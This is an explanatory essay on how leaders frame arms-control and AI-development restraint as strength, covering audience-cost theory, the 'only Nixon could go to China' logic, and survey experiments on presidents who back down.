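# Presenting restraint as strength: leaders' rhetoric on arms control and AI

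## What it means to present restraint as strength

States in an arms or technology race sometimes choose not to build, test or deploy something they could. Leaders who make that choice have to defend it at home against opponents who will call it weakness, and many reply that holding back shows confidence or serves the country better than pressing on would. American presidents from Dwight Eisenhower to Barack Obama argued this way about nuclear weapons, and more recently some officials and heads of AI companies have done so about artificial intelligence. The rhetoric itself may not reduce the political damage. A leader may avoid damage because of a bargain with critics, or because the public never learned what the leader gave up.

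On June 10, 1963, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. Kennedy (1963), in *American University Commencement*, said that Americans did not need threats to prove their resolve, and closed by describing them as "confident and unafraid." The N.Z. Press Association's *Test-Ban Talks in Moscow Agreed* reported reactions from Congress to the same announcement. Senator Barry Goldwater called the decision a "dreadful mistake," and Craig Hosmer, the Republican spokesman on test-ban policy, described Kennedy as going "hat in hand to Moscow."

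The argument over AI is similar. Amodei heads Anthropic, a leading AI company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slower pace in frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time, and the work of building their successors) and maintained that the United States could keep its lead in a coordinated slowdown. Leavy (2026) took the opposite view in the headline *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

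### Restraint, concession and cost

A state shows restraint when it does not build, test, deploy or speed up something that it could. Restraint becomes a concession when it gives a rival something the rival wants, whether or not the rival gives something back. A government that drops an expensive weapon no rival feared has shown restraint but conceded nothing. Domestic loss is the approval, votes in the legislature, or allies in the party and the military that a leader gives up by conceding.

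Leaders can try to limit the damage from a concession through framing, concealment or compensation. Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)* reproduces the communication scholar Robert Entman's definition of framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, so as to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, who is to blame or what to do. Framing a concession means choosing which reasons and comparisons an audience uses to judge a decision it can see. People may well judge a test halt differently depending on whether they compare it with last year's testing program, the rival's program or the danger of nuclear war.

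Concealment means hiding from the audience that a leader made a concession, or what the concession was. The best-known nuclear example is Kennedy's secret pledge to remove American missiles from Turkey. The pledge stayed unknown for years, according to Itemlive's *JFK's arms control treaty still major milestone* (2013).

Compensation is what domestic opponents receive for accepting a concession. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium*, studied how presidents won Senate approval for arms treaties and found that the compensation was usually more military effort in areas the treaty left alone. This is because a senator who vouches for a treaty has to argue convincingly that the country will remain safe, and a favor unrelated to defense would undercut that argument. The compensation also shrinks the concession, since new weapons in one category partly offset the cut in another.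 Presidents known as doves, who prefer accommodation with rivals, tend to give more compensation than hawks, who prefer firmness and so gain extra trust when they propose a concession.

### Five recurring frames

Leaders who defend restraint, and the people who defend it on their behalf, return to a small stock of arguments.

- *We can afford it because we are ahead.* Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reported the view of nuclear specialists that a return to full American weapons tests would prompt other countries to test as well and let them catch up.
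- *It serves our own interest.* Clinton (1999), in *The President's Radio Address*, recommended a treaty banning all nuclear tests as the best way to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.
- *It puts the rival on the spot.* Clinton (1993), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, extended an American pause in testing for as long as no other nation tested, and called on the other nuclear powers to do the same.
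- *We can verify it, so we need not trust anyone.* Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside every frontier AI company, with access like that of employees, to check that each one keeps its safety commitments.
- *It is separate from the contest, which goes on.* When the United States and China agreed in November 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that this had "nothing to do with competition," according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

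Most of these arguments rest on a factual premise that opponents can attack without addressing the rhetoric. Clinton justified the 1993 pause partly on the ground that the American arsenal was safe and reliable, so the benefits of further tests would not justify losing influence over other countries' testing. Two years later he announced a complete ban. The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* replied that no country can keep a stockpile reliable without testing, and concluded that the president had committed the nation to "unilateral nuclear disarmament." If that premise is right, expressing confidence does not help the case for a ban. Opponents can also dispute the claim to be ahead. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein 2025) tried to interpret President Donald Trump's order to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The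 order implies that the long American halt had been a handicap, whereas the specialists in Losey's article saw it as a lead worth protecting.

Leaders also combine the arguments. In January 1963, months before the university speech, Kennedy (1963), in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, postponed a series of underground tests for the sake of negotiations and in the next sentence promised to keep the country ready to resume at any time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, paired coordination with China on AI safety with continued controls on exports to China. These combinations make it hard to tell which argument persuaded anyone, if any did. The fifth frame raises a further difficulty, because the more completely a leader separates an act of restraint from the competition, the less the rival may gain from it, until the rival receives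 nothing of value and the leader has nothing left to defend.

### Four questions and four outcomes

Four questions help to separate the effect of a frame from everything else that happens around a concession.

How much a leader gives up through restraint depends on what the state would otherwise have done. A promise never to do something that nobody had planned may still reassure a rival, but the military loses little by it and critics have little to attack.

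A leader's restraint can be open to public view even when few people notice it. In December 2010, just before the Senate voted on New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, a Pew survey cited by Kreps and colleagues found majority support for the treaty. But 52 percent of respondents had heard only a little about it and 31 percent had heard nothing. Obama had hidden nothing from them; the Senate debate was public, but most people were not following it.

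One way to assess the framing is to compare the opposition a leader expected with the opposition that appeared. Private estimates from before the event are better evidence of those expectations than later recollections. In January 1972 Richard Nixon's officials were hearing that at most twenty senators would oppose the first strategic arms agreements with Moscow, known as SALT I, and two did. Successful framing should produce a gap like that, but so would successful bargaining.

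What opponents receive is not a concession if the leader wanted it anyway. Nixon's government agreed to new submarines and bombers when the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, asked for them, but Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later described these as steps the government was "determined to do anyway." Money that a president would have spent regardless may still soothe the generals, but it is weak evidence that the president had to make concessions to win their consent.

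The answers sort cases with a low domestic cost into four outcomes.

| Outcome | Did the leader give something up? | Could the public see it? | Why opposition stayed low | What opponents received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The frame lowered the cost | Yes | Yes | Some critics or waverers accepted the argument | Little or nothing |
| Compensation bought acceptance | Yes | Yes | Critics got something they valued | New weapons, spending or binding conditions |
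| The leader hid the concession | Yes | No, or only part of it | Critics did not know what to oppose | Usually nothing |
| The leader conceded nothing | No | Does not matter | Critics had little to oppose | Usually nothing |

Some real cases fit more than one row. A president can defend the public half of a deal with a confident speech, hide the other half, and promise the air force a new bomber in the same month. It is then useful to ask which of the three was necessary for the outcome, though we often can't tell from the record.

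The table also leaves out failures, in which a leader makes or attempts a concession, argues for it, and suffers the full political damage. The clearest example is the treaty banning all nuclear tests. Clinton (1995), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, had attached safeguards to the ban, including upkeep of the weapons laboratories and readiness to resume testing, which look much like compensation for skeptics. He appealed to American security in a radio address in October 1999. Days later the Senate rejected the treaty, which needed a two-thirds majority, by a vote of 48 to 51. Every Democrat who voted was in favor, as were 7 percent of Republicans.

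### Measuring the cost, and what caused it

Legislative votes are the firmest measure of the political damage a leader suffers at home, because each vote puts a politician's position on record. The split by party is usually more informative than the total. Kreps and colleagues found that the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere won 76 percent of the Republican senators who voted, while New START won 32 percent, although both treaties passed. Vote counts leave out agreements that leaders never put to a vote. Jimmy Carter withdrew the second strategic arms treaty, SALT II, in 1980 before the Senate could reject it. Presidents who expect opposition also have reason to design a deal as an executive agreement, which avoids the two-thirds requirement. A record with few defeats may therefore show that leaders avoided votes they expected to lose.

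Amendments and conditions can reveal some of the political damage that a final vote count doesn't show. The Senate approved SALT I by 88 to 2, but Senator Henry Jackson, the leading hawk in either party, secured an amendment demanding equal limits in any later treaty. The White House backed the amendment, which became important in the fight over SALT II. Nixon avoided most of the political damage from SALT I, and some of it fell on a successor.

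Public dissent by officials, especially military officers, can do more damage than the number of dissenters would suggest, because legislators rely on them to judge safety. Nixon told his aide Alexander Haig to assure prominent conservatives "that the military totally supports what we are doing." Silence from the generals is harder to interpret. They may have been persuaded, but presidents also choose the Joint Chiefs and can appoint people who already agree with them, or win over doubters with weapons programs.

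Polls are the weakest evidence on this subject, though people often turn to them first. Support for a treaty among people who have barely heard of it could change quickly once opponents began to campaign. Approval ratings are even less useful because they also respond to the economy and many other things happening in the same weeks.

Even a real fall in opposition after a speech would not show that the speech caused it. Edwards, in *On Deaf Ears*, examined hundreds of opinion polls and found that presidents, even those famous as communicators, typically fail to change public opinion. The Monkey Cage's *What Can Presidential Speeches Do?* (2011) gives the example of Ronald Reagan, who could not move the public on aid to the Nicaraguan contras and saw support for more defense spending fall soon after he argued for it. A speech can also backfire. The Pew Research Center cites the journalist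 Ezra Klein's observation that a prominent presidential address sometimes turns an issue into a partisan test of strength.

These findings should lower expectations of framing, but they do not show that it has no effect. A treaty may depend on a few undecided senators, and a good argument might persuade them, or give them something to tell their voters, without changing the results of a national poll.

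Speeches usually coincide with other events that could affect the outcome. A 1963 press clipping in the CIA's files says that Kennedy's aides had spent weeks building support for a test ban and already had a private promise of help from Eisenhower. Anyone who credits a speech with the Senate's later approval has to explain why this work would not have been enough without it.

The deepest problem is that leaders tend to propose concessions they expect to survive and drop the ones that would ruin them, so the cases available for study lean toward those where the political damage already looked bearable. Trager (2024) met this problem in *A Preference for War*, a study of how the public judges settlements with an adversary, and turned to a randomized survey experiment on a large national sample of American adults. An experiment lets a researcher hold the concession fixed and vary only the words,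 which historical cases don't allow. The nearest substitute is to check private records for whether critics softened after they heard the argument but before anyone offered them a bargain, and for what reason they gave to people they had no need to impress.

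## Why a leader's words might lower the cost of a concession

Most theories about how leaders' words expose them to punishment at home began with threats. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modeled an international crisis as a contest of endurance in which the leader on either side can attack, back down or escalate at each moment. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, a penalty at home for abandoning a public stand, which grows as the confrontation goes on. The prospect of a heavy penalty helps a leader convince the rival that they won't back down. Fearon concluded that democracies, where the audience has more power over the leader, should back down less often than dictatorships.

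Arms restraint rarely fits this picture exactly, since a president who stops testing a weapon has usually not threatened anyone beforehand. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, point to Fearon's distinction between audience costs and the loss of the thing in dispute. That loss is the same whether the leader concedes on the first day or after weeks of escalation, and audience costs come on top of it. A president who cancels a missile that nobody had campaigned on loses only the missile, but one who had promised at every rally to build it also faces audience costs.

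A leader needs a different argument to reduce each cost. To lower the cost of conceding, the leader has to persuade people that the country gave up little or got something good in return, while reducing an audience cost requires explaining why the decision does not break the earlier promise. Snyder and Borghard list such explanations, many of them from older research on crises. A leader can say that the threat never covered what the rival did, that the rival gave way on something else, or that the response will come later in another form, such as a bigger defense budget. Leaders also word their threats vaguely so that they can back out of them. Reiter (2025) goes further and argues that states generally prefer flexible policies to tying their own hands.

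Audience costs may not matter much. Snyder and Borghard looked for them in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. The public cared more about the substance of a policy than about the leader's consistency, and no dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) describes research that similarly found people cared more about whether a leader seemed competent than about the nation's reputation. If so, leaders who hold back have less to fear from breaking old promises than from doubts about whether the concession is safe. Most voters cannot judge its safety themselves, so they have to decide whom to trust.

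### Why hawks may find it easier

Cukierman and Tommasi (1998), in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, explained why voters might trust a policy more when it comes from a politician unlikely to propose it. Politicians in office know more than voters about how a policy will turn out, and voters are unsure how ideological those politicians are. When a dove proposes a concession, voters can't tell whether circumstances justify it or the dove just likes concessions. A hawk's proposal raises less doubt, because a hawk would normally prefer not to make it. Richard Nixon, for example, had a long anticommunist record when he opened relations with China.

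The working paper, Cukierman and Tommasi (1995), includes a simple version of the model in which voters approve or reject a proposal in a referendum. Applied to arms, this version assumes that circumstances make a large concession good for most people with probability *p*, and a large build-up good for most people with the same probability. The rest of the time, the existing policy is about right. Only the leader knows which of the three cases is true.

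A dove in this model proposes the concession both when circumstances call for it and in ordinary times. Voters who hear a dove propose it therefore put the chance that it is needed at *p*/(1 − *p*). If *p* is 20 percent, that chance is 25 percent, and they vote no, even when the dove is right. A hawk proposes the concession only when circumstances call for it, so voters can be certain it is needed and vote yes.

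This result holds only if the leaders' biases are strong enough to show in ordinary times, but not so strong that a hawk would refuse a concession the country badly needed. It also requires *p* to be below one third. If concessions were needed more often than that, voters would accept them from any leader, not only a hawk.

The advantage also applies mainly to large and unusual moves. In a second version of the model, with elections in place of a referendum, moderate policies come more often from the party that favors them, and the pattern reverses only for extreme policies. A modest cut in a huge arsenal is therefore unlikely to show the effect.

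Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, adds that the hawk's advantage depends on elections. In a dictatorship, anyone able to remove the leader tends to be an insider who knows foreign affairs well and doesn't need a hawk's word to judge whether a deal is safe. Doves there are therefore freer to act on their preferences. This helps explain how Mikhail Gorbachev, a dove, could contribute at least as much to ending the Cold War as Ronald Reagan, a hawk.

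Apart from any effect on trust, hawks may also gain from conceding because diplomacy moves the leader of a hawkish party toward the middle, which may please the typical voter. Goldfien cites Kenneth Schultz's 2005 article *The Politics of Risking Peace* for this point. Doves can have the opposite incentive, to take harder positions so they don't look soft.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. A voter initially thinks a proposed concession has a 50 percent chance of being safe. The voter knows that a dove would propose it 90 percent of the time if it were safe and 60 percent if it were not, and that a hawk would propose it 50 percent of the time if it were safe and 5 percent if it were not.

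In 1,000 such situations, half of them safe, the dove proposes the concession in 450 safe cases and 300 unsafe ones, so 60 percent of the dove's proposals are safe. The hawk proposes it in 250 safe cases and only 25 unsafe ones, so about 91 percent of the hawk's proposals are safe. This makes the hawk more credible, but the hawk also passes up 250 safe concessions, compared with the dove's 50. Goldfien describes the same trade-off between a hawk's credibility at home and a dove's greater motivation to make a deal.

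Now suppose the president gives a speech saying the country is strong enough to hold back. If either kind of president would give the same speech whether or not the concession was safe, the voter learns nothing from it and the dove stays at 60 percent.

A military endorsement is informative if the generals are selective. Suppose they endorse 80 percent of safe concessions and 20 percent of unsafe ones, and judge independently of the president. They are then four times as likely to endorse a safe concession as an unsafe one. Their endorsement raises the odds that the dove's proposal is safe from 1.5:1 to 6:1, a probability of about 86 percent.

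| What the voter sees | Belief that the concession is safe |
|---|---|
| No proposal yet | 50% |
| A dove proposes it | 60% |
| A dove proposes it and gives a speech that any president would give | 60% |
| A dove proposes it and the military endorses it | 86% |
| A dove proposes it and the military declines to endorse it | 27% |
| A hawk proposes it | 91% |
| A hawk proposes it and the military declines to endorse it | 71% |

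Even if the generals refuse to support a hawkish leader, that leader is still more believable than a dovish one who has not asked for their support. This would give doves a strong reason to bargain with the military before announcing anything.

The endorsement is less persuasive when the president has picked generals who already agreed. If they would back 90 percent of safe concessions and 70 percent of unsafe ones, their support lifts the dove only to about 66 percent. But in the model built by Kreps and colleagues, a legislator who specializes in defense can receive a favor for supporting a treaty and still persuade other legislators who know about the favor, if the specialist is hawkish enough. A favor large enough to win such a legislator's support for a safe treaty may be too small to win it for a dangerous one.

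### What a speech could still change

A speech can inform voters if it includes a claim that would be hard for a leader to make falsely. A president might announce that inspectors will have access to particular sites, or give figures that opponents in the legislature can check. A president who knows the deal is bad would risk exposure by making such a statement. If a dove would make it twice as often when the concession was safe as when it was unsafe, the voter in the example would go from 60 to 75 percent confident that the concession is safe. Cukierman and Tommasi likewise treat a leader's announcement as more than talk when it commits the leader to the policy.

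A speech about strength could also win support for a concession by persuading voters that they have less to lose if the rival cheats, even if they are no more confident that the concession is safe. Suppose a voter expects to gain 3 units of security if the rival behaves and to lose 7 if it cheats. The voter should support the concession only if the chance that it is safe is above 70 percent, and so should reject the dove's proposal, which has a 60 percent chance. Then the president persuades the voter that the country is far enough ahead that it would lose only 4 if the rival cheated. The threshold falls to about 57 percent, and the voter should now support the dove's proposal.

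This seems to me the most plausible way in which presenting restraint as strength could lower its domestic cost.

Presenting restraint as strength requires voters to believe that the country is ahead, and a dove who wants the deal has a motive to exaggerate the lead.

Neither kind of argument helps much when people object on principle. In *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, Cowen and Sutter (1998) distinguish issues that depend on information, where everyone could agree once they knew the facts, from issues that depend on values, where agreement is impossible. A voter who thinks any bargain with a hostile government is wrong will still oppose one after learning that it is safe.

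### The rival hears the same words

A leader who tells voters that the country gave up nothing is also telling the rival that it received nothing. If the rival believes this, it has less reason to offer anything in return. But if the leader tells the rival that the concession was generous, critics at home can quote the remark. Having to address both audiences limits how far a leader can play down a concession in public.

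The problem is milder when the two sides value the same thing differently. A government can truthfully say that it no longer needs an old missile, while its rival is glad to see the missile removed. The problem is also milder when the rival can observe the restraint directly. A country that can detect nuclear tests does not need a speech to know that they have stopped. Promises about future intentions are harder, because the rival has little evidence beyond what the leader says.

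Rivals may also understand why a leader talks tough at home. During the talks that led to Nixon's visit to China, Premier Zhou Enlai pressed Henry Kissinger about the American position on Taiwan. Kissinger replied, "Let me separate what we can say and what our policy is," according to New Lines Magazine's *The Diplomatic Subterfuge That Led to the Dangerous Standoff Over Taiwan Today*. Zhou accepted this distinction, partly because he feared attacks from hardliners in his own party. But a rival that has learned to ignore a leader's public statements needs some other reason to believe private assurances.

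### Why a rival might believe a secret promise

Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors*, argues that a leader's private promises can be credible even though they are easy to make and no audience will punish the leader for breaking them. When a leader who faces strong opposition at home secretly reassures an enemy, the enemy can hurt the leader by revealing the promise to domestic critics. A leader who was only pretending to be friendly would have less reason to take that risk, so the enemy can infer that the reassurance is sincere.

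In Fearon's theory, the prospect of punishment at home makes a leader's public threats believable, and in Yarhi-Milo's it does the same for private reassurances. Secrecy should therefore work best for leaders whose voters would be most upset to learn the truth. A leader who had already persuaded the public to accept the concession would have little to fear from a leak, so a private reassurance would prove little to the rival.

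Yarhi-Milo tests the theory on the secret talks between Israeli officials and the Palestine Liberation Organization that produced the 1993 Oslo accord, and on Nixon's assurances to Chinese leaders in 1972. After years of seeking the American records, the National Security Archive published the full texts of Nixon's conversations with Zhou, which include assurances on Taiwan. Kissinger had claimed that Zhou spent very little time on Taiwan. The historian Tucker writes that Nixon knew he had to appear concerned about Taiwan to satisfy constituencies at home. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *What is the Secret Agreement between the United States and China* reports that Jimmy Carter's national security adviser read the transcripts, called Nixon's promises a "secret pledge," and told Chinese leaders in 1978 that the United States would honor it.

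The episode fits the theory, but a simpler explanation also fits. Nixon and Zhou both wanted better relations for strategic reasons, so China might have believed Nixon even without leverage over him. If Zhou was right to fear the hardliners, a leak would have hurt him too, which makes the threat to leak less convincing.

Whether a leak hurts a leader depends on who hears about it. Slantchev argues that the media help leaders in democracies generate audience costs, but only where institutions protect the media from political manipulation. A rival's revelation would likewise do less damage where the government could suppress or discredit the news.

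Public statements may carry more information than this account implies. Yoder and Spaniel (2022) argue in *Costly Concealment* that a state with hostile plans finds it hard to keep up a friendly appearance. Its officials have to communicate to plan and carry out the policy, and some of what they write or say may get out. Restricting their communication reduces that risk but makes the policy worse. So if a fairly open government makes cooperative statements for a long time and no sign of hostile planning emerges, its rival has some reason to feel reassured. A leader who calls every act of restraint a victory over the rival gives up some of that benefit.

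### Do voters reason this way?

The voter in the worked example knows each leader's record, estimates how often that leader would propose a bad deal, and revises a belief accordingly. Real voters may not reason this way. Most Americans were not following the New START debate, and people who do not know what a treaty contains are unlikely to work out what its sponsor's reputation implies about it.

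They may follow their party's leaders instead, which could produce the same pattern of support. Suppose that half of all legislators belong to a dovish party and half to a hawkish one, that doves support any arms treaty on its merits, and that everyone supports a president of their own party. A treaty from a hawkish president would win every vote, while one from a dovish president would win only the doves and fail. This would happen even if no legislator had learned anything about whether the treaty was safe. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty in their model, where a legislator's hawkishness and a partisan wish to deny the president a victory have similar effects and may be impossible to tell apart.

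Researchers also disagree about which leaders were hawks. Cukierman and Tommasi count the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat among the hawks who made peace, while Goldfien counts him as a dove. If researchers classify leaders after seeing what they did, almost any peace agreement can support the theory. A fair test has to classify them by what they said and did before the concession. Kreps and colleagues also note that leaders who regularly acted against type would soon lose the reputation that gave them the advantage.

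### What the evidence should show if the theory is right

These arguments lead to different expectations about experiments and historical cases.

- If hawks benefit from extra trust, they should win more support than doves for the same concession, and the gap should shrink when people receive independent evidence that the concession is safe. If party loyalty explains the gap, it should appear mostly among the leader's own supporters and survive that evidence.
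- If audience costs matter, a leader who earlier promised the opposite should lose more support than one who made no promise, even when both concede the same thing.
- If talk of strength works by making a mistake seem less dangerous, it should help most among people who already believe that their country is ahead. It should do little for people who think the rival is catching up.
- If voters and legislators want information about safety, an endorsement from a skeptical general or senator should move them more than the president's own speech. A refusal to endorse should hurt a dove more than a hawk.
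- If a leader keeps a concession secret, private records should show that the leader expected serious opposition. Where the leader also had a confident public argument available, as Kennedy arguably did over the missiles in Turkey, the secrecy suggests that he did not expect the argument to be enough.
- If the two-audience problem is serious, rivals should ask for private assurances or visible action whenever a leader's public language denies that there was any concession.

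## Survey experiments on leaders who concede

Since 2007 political scientists have tested predictions like these by asking people to judge imaginary presidents. Each respondent reads a short story about what a president said and did in a foreign crisis, then says whether they approve. The researchers write several versions of the story that differ in one detail, such as whether the president first made a threat, and assign them at random. Random assignment should make the groups alike in age, party and temperament, so if one group approves of the president much more than another, the detail is almost certainly the reason.

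Random assignment also helps because real presidents tend to avoid concessions that would ruin them. In a survey, researchers can describe any president as backing down, including the kind who never would in office.

Most of the stories in these experiments are about threats of war, and none is about an arms treaty. They are better evidence about how people react to a leader who concedes than about weapons programs.

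### What people punish

Tomz's *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007) set the pattern for this research. Respondents read a scenario in which a foreign country invades its neighbor. Some read that the president kept the United States out from the start, and others that the president threatened to send troops and then did not. American forces stay home and the invasion goes ahead in both versions, so the difference in the president's approval between the two groups measures the audience cost separately from the public's reaction to the loss of the neighbor.

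In Tomz's experiment, a president's failure to carry out a threat against an invader lowered approval by 16 percentage points, according to *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015), which reused the design. When Tomz asked people why they disapproved, 72 percent said the president had said one thing and done another. Tomz also varied the invader's form of government, motives and strength, and how much the United States had at stake, and found a penalty across a wide range of conditions.

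A president loses more approval by backing down from a specific threat than from a vague one. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck (2011) ran two survey experiments on Americans, with 10,400 people in 2006 and 2,500 in 2008. In the 2006 experiment, 40 percent approved of a president who stayed out from the start when a smaller country was invaded. Approval was 25 percent if the president stayed out after saying that the United States would not tolerate the invasion, and 16 percent after saying that the American military would protect the smaller country. A leader who spoke generally about keeping the country strong should likewise find it easier to cancel a missile than one who promised to build it.

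The 2008 experiment also included scenarios in which the president went to war. After a specific threat, 24 percent approved of a president who backed down, while 40 percent approved of one who fought for a year, lost more than 4,000 American troops and failed to drive the invader out. Approval was 55 percent for a president who won with the same losses. On these numbers, a president who has made a specific threat does better in the polls by losing a war than by backing down. A leader who has promised a particular weapon may face a milder version of this incentive, to build it even after it has stopped being useful. Trager, writing about a dispute between the United States and Russia over Arctic territory, argues that aggressive public rhetoric also makes it harder for adversaries to compromise.

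Audiences may judge a leader who backs down more harshly than one who stays out partly because they dislike the threat itself, and not only the inconsistency. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) argue that audiences also punish leaders for threatening force, which they call a belligerence cost. A person who dislikes threats will think less of a president who makes one, whether or not the president carries it out.

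The experiment by Levy and colleagues allows a rough estimate of each part. They recruited 2,226 people online in the summer of 2014 and added a scenario in which a president promises to stay out of the conflict and then sends troops, so the study covers all four combinations of words and deeds. The table shows the share of respondents who approved.

| What the president said first | Did not use force | Used force |
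|---|---|---|
| Threatened to send troops | 29% | 53% |
| Promised to stay out | 51% | 41% |

Presidents who kept their word averaged 52 percent, 17 points more than those who broke it, who averaged 35. Presidents who promised to stay out averaged 46 percent, 5 points more than those who made a threat, who averaged 41. If the two effects add together, the 22 points a president loses by backing down consist of 17 for inconsistency and 5 for having made the threat. A president who breaks a promise to stay out loses only 12 points compared with one who threatens force and uses it, because the president who breaks that promise never made a threat.

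Levy and colleagues consider other reasons for the difference between 22 and 12. People may assume that a president who goes to war after promising not to must have learned something new. Respondents were 8 points more likely to believe this about a president who went in than about one who backed out. People may also hear a promise to stay out as a promise to stay out for now.

The smaller penalty may not be reliable. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment, run in July and August 2021. Backing out of a threat still reduced support for the president, but people were no less supportive of a president who broke a promise to stay out than of one who acted consistently.

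A promise not to test or deploy a weapon resembles the promise to stay out. If the 2021 result carries over to arms restraint, leaders can make such promises without much fear of the consequences at home if they break them. That makes restraint easier to announce, but a rival who understands this has less reason to rely on the announcement.

Duck of Minerva raises a broader doubt about all these penalties. Survey respondents dislike inconsistency in politicians on any subject, so they will disapprove of a hypothetical president who says one thing and does another, whatever the foreign policy. The penalty may therefore be a poor measure of whether people fear for the country's reputation abroad. This could help explain why Snyder and Borghard found few audience costs in real crises, where the public had more to think about than whether the president had been consistent.

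### What an explanation can do

The best evidence that words can reduce the penalty comes from experiments in which a president cites new information. Levendusky and Horowitz (2012) ran the first such experiment, and Levy and colleagues report its figures. Approval was 33 percent among people who read about a president who never entered the crisis, and 39 percent among those who read about one who made a threat, received new information and then backed down. The 6-point difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the president who backed down did at least as well as the one who stayed out.

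Levy and colleagues found a much larger effect. Approval was 29 percent for a president who backed down without giving a reason. It rose to 65 percent among respondents who read that the president had received new information suggesting that involvement was not in the American interest, and that military experts agreed. This was 14 points higher than approval for a president who stayed out from the start.

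The results don't show that people reward a change of mind, because the president who stayed out from the start gave no reason and might have reached 65 percent or more by citing the same information. The fairer comparison is between the two presidents who backed down, where giving an explanation added 36 points.

Because the explanation combined new information with expert agreement, Levy and colleagues ran a follow-up survey that tested each alone and both together. All three versions reduced the penalty, and new information reduced it slightly more than expert agreement did.

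Explanations helped less when presidents broke a promise to stay out. Citing new information raised their approval from 41 to 51 percent, about the same as for presidents who had threatened force and used it. These presidents had less approval to regain, and if many respondents had already assumed that the president knew something new, saying so would add little.

Trager and Vavreck tested an explanation closer to ordinary political speech. In their scenario, the president backed down, said that using force was not in American interests at that time, and promised to use diplomatic pressure to make the invader withdraw. The penalty was no smaller than when the president said nothing.

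The most likely reason is that the two surveys gave respondents different reasons for belief. Levy and colleagues told people, as part of the story, that the information had arrived and that the experts agreed, so respondents had no reason to doubt it. Trager and Vavreck told people only what the president said, which any president in that position might have said. Their respondents seem to have reacted much like the voter in the earlier worked example.

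The contrast is only suggestive, because the studies also differed in their samples, years and wording. The president in Trager and Vavreck's story made a new promise while breaking an old one, so some people may have discounted the new promise.

A leader who says the country is strong enough to hold back is probably in the weaker position, at least until someone else confirms that strength. Public evidence of a lead, or a general willing to vouch for one, would make the case more like the explanation that worked.

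Which explanation helps should also depend on what people worry about. Levy and colleagues asked respondents about the president's competence, the country's reputation, and whether other countries would believe American threats and promises in future. Doubts about future threats and promises explained more of the punishment than the other two factors, while competence had a smaller and less consistent effect. Levendusky and Horowitz, however, found that judgments of competence were important. If people mainly fear that other countries will no longer believe their own, a leader should show that the original commitment had conditions, but if they mainly doubt the leader's judgment, the leader should show that the decision rests on good information. Talk of national confidence does not clearly address either worry.

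### Who proposes the concession, and who supports it

In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), Mattes and Weeks studied something closer to arms restraint. They described one of their experiments in Good Authority's *Trump wants a deal with the Taliban* (2020). In April and May 2017, 1,200 American adults read about a president in 2027 who faces a dispute with China in the Arctic. Half read that the president removed American troops and canceled military exercises there, and half read that the president kept the existing policy. The story also described the president, at random, as a hawk or a dove and, independently, as a Democrat or a Republican.

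Withdrawing the troops raised disapproval of a dove by 35.4 percentage points and of a hawk by 12. A hawkish reputation therefore reduced the increase in disapproval by about two thirds, but on average people still preferred either kind of president to leave the troops where they were.

The experiment also helps separate extra trust in hawks from loyalty to a hawkish party. Mattes and Weeks assigned reputation and party separately, so hawks in their study were as likely to be Democrats as doves were, and party loyalty can't explain a gap between the two.

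After recording these reactions, the researchers told people how China had responded. When China took advantage of the withdrawal, both presidents lost approval, but the dove lost much more. When China responded in a friendly way, the hawk gained approval and the dove still lost some.

This last result is hard to explain with the simplest version of the trust theory, in which voters use a leader's reputation to guess whether a concession is safe. Once China has behaved well, they have much less to guess about, and a dove who turned out to be right should get some credit. One friendly response may not have settled the question, since China could still cheat later. But people may also be judging the leader, and a dove who makes a successful concession still looks like someone who might make a bad one next time. Mattes and Weeks found that when a hawk made the concession, respondents were more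 confident that it served the national interest and also more likely to regard the president as a moderate.

The foreign leader's reputation matters as well. In November 2019 Mattes and Weeks surveyed 1,455 people and varied whether the foreign leader was a hawk or a dove. Respondents were more opposed to reconciliation with a hawk because they doubted that the hawk's country would keep its side of the bargain. If foreign publics reason the same way, the reputation that protects a hawk at home would make the hawk's offers less believable abroad. This would limit the against-type advantage, since most concessions are worth more if the rival returns them.

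Outside experiments, voters are seldom told that a president is a hawk, but they do know the president's party. Trager and Vavreck's 2008 experiment shows how party loyalty can hide the hawk's advantage. When the president stayed out of the conflict, 34 percent of all respondents approved if he was a Republican and 37 percent if he was a Democrat, which is no meaningful difference. Democratic respondents reacted mainly to the party label. Only 17 percent of them approved of the Republican, while 56 percent approved of the Democrat.

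Independents reacted more as the theory predicts. Among them, 65 percent disapproved of a Democratic president who stayed out, while 23 percent disapproved of a Republican who did the same. That 42-point gap comes from only 47 independents across both versions of the story. If about half of them read each version, a rough calculation puts the true gap between 17 and 67 points, so the direction is believable but the size is very uncertain.

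Trager and Vavreck also ran a smaller experiment on 664 students after the 2008 election, in which the president was always a Democrat and only his reputation for hawkishness varied. The results closely matched the differences between the parties in the main study. This supports the idea that people use party as a rough guide to whether a president is a hawk, at least when party loyalty doesn't determine their opinion.

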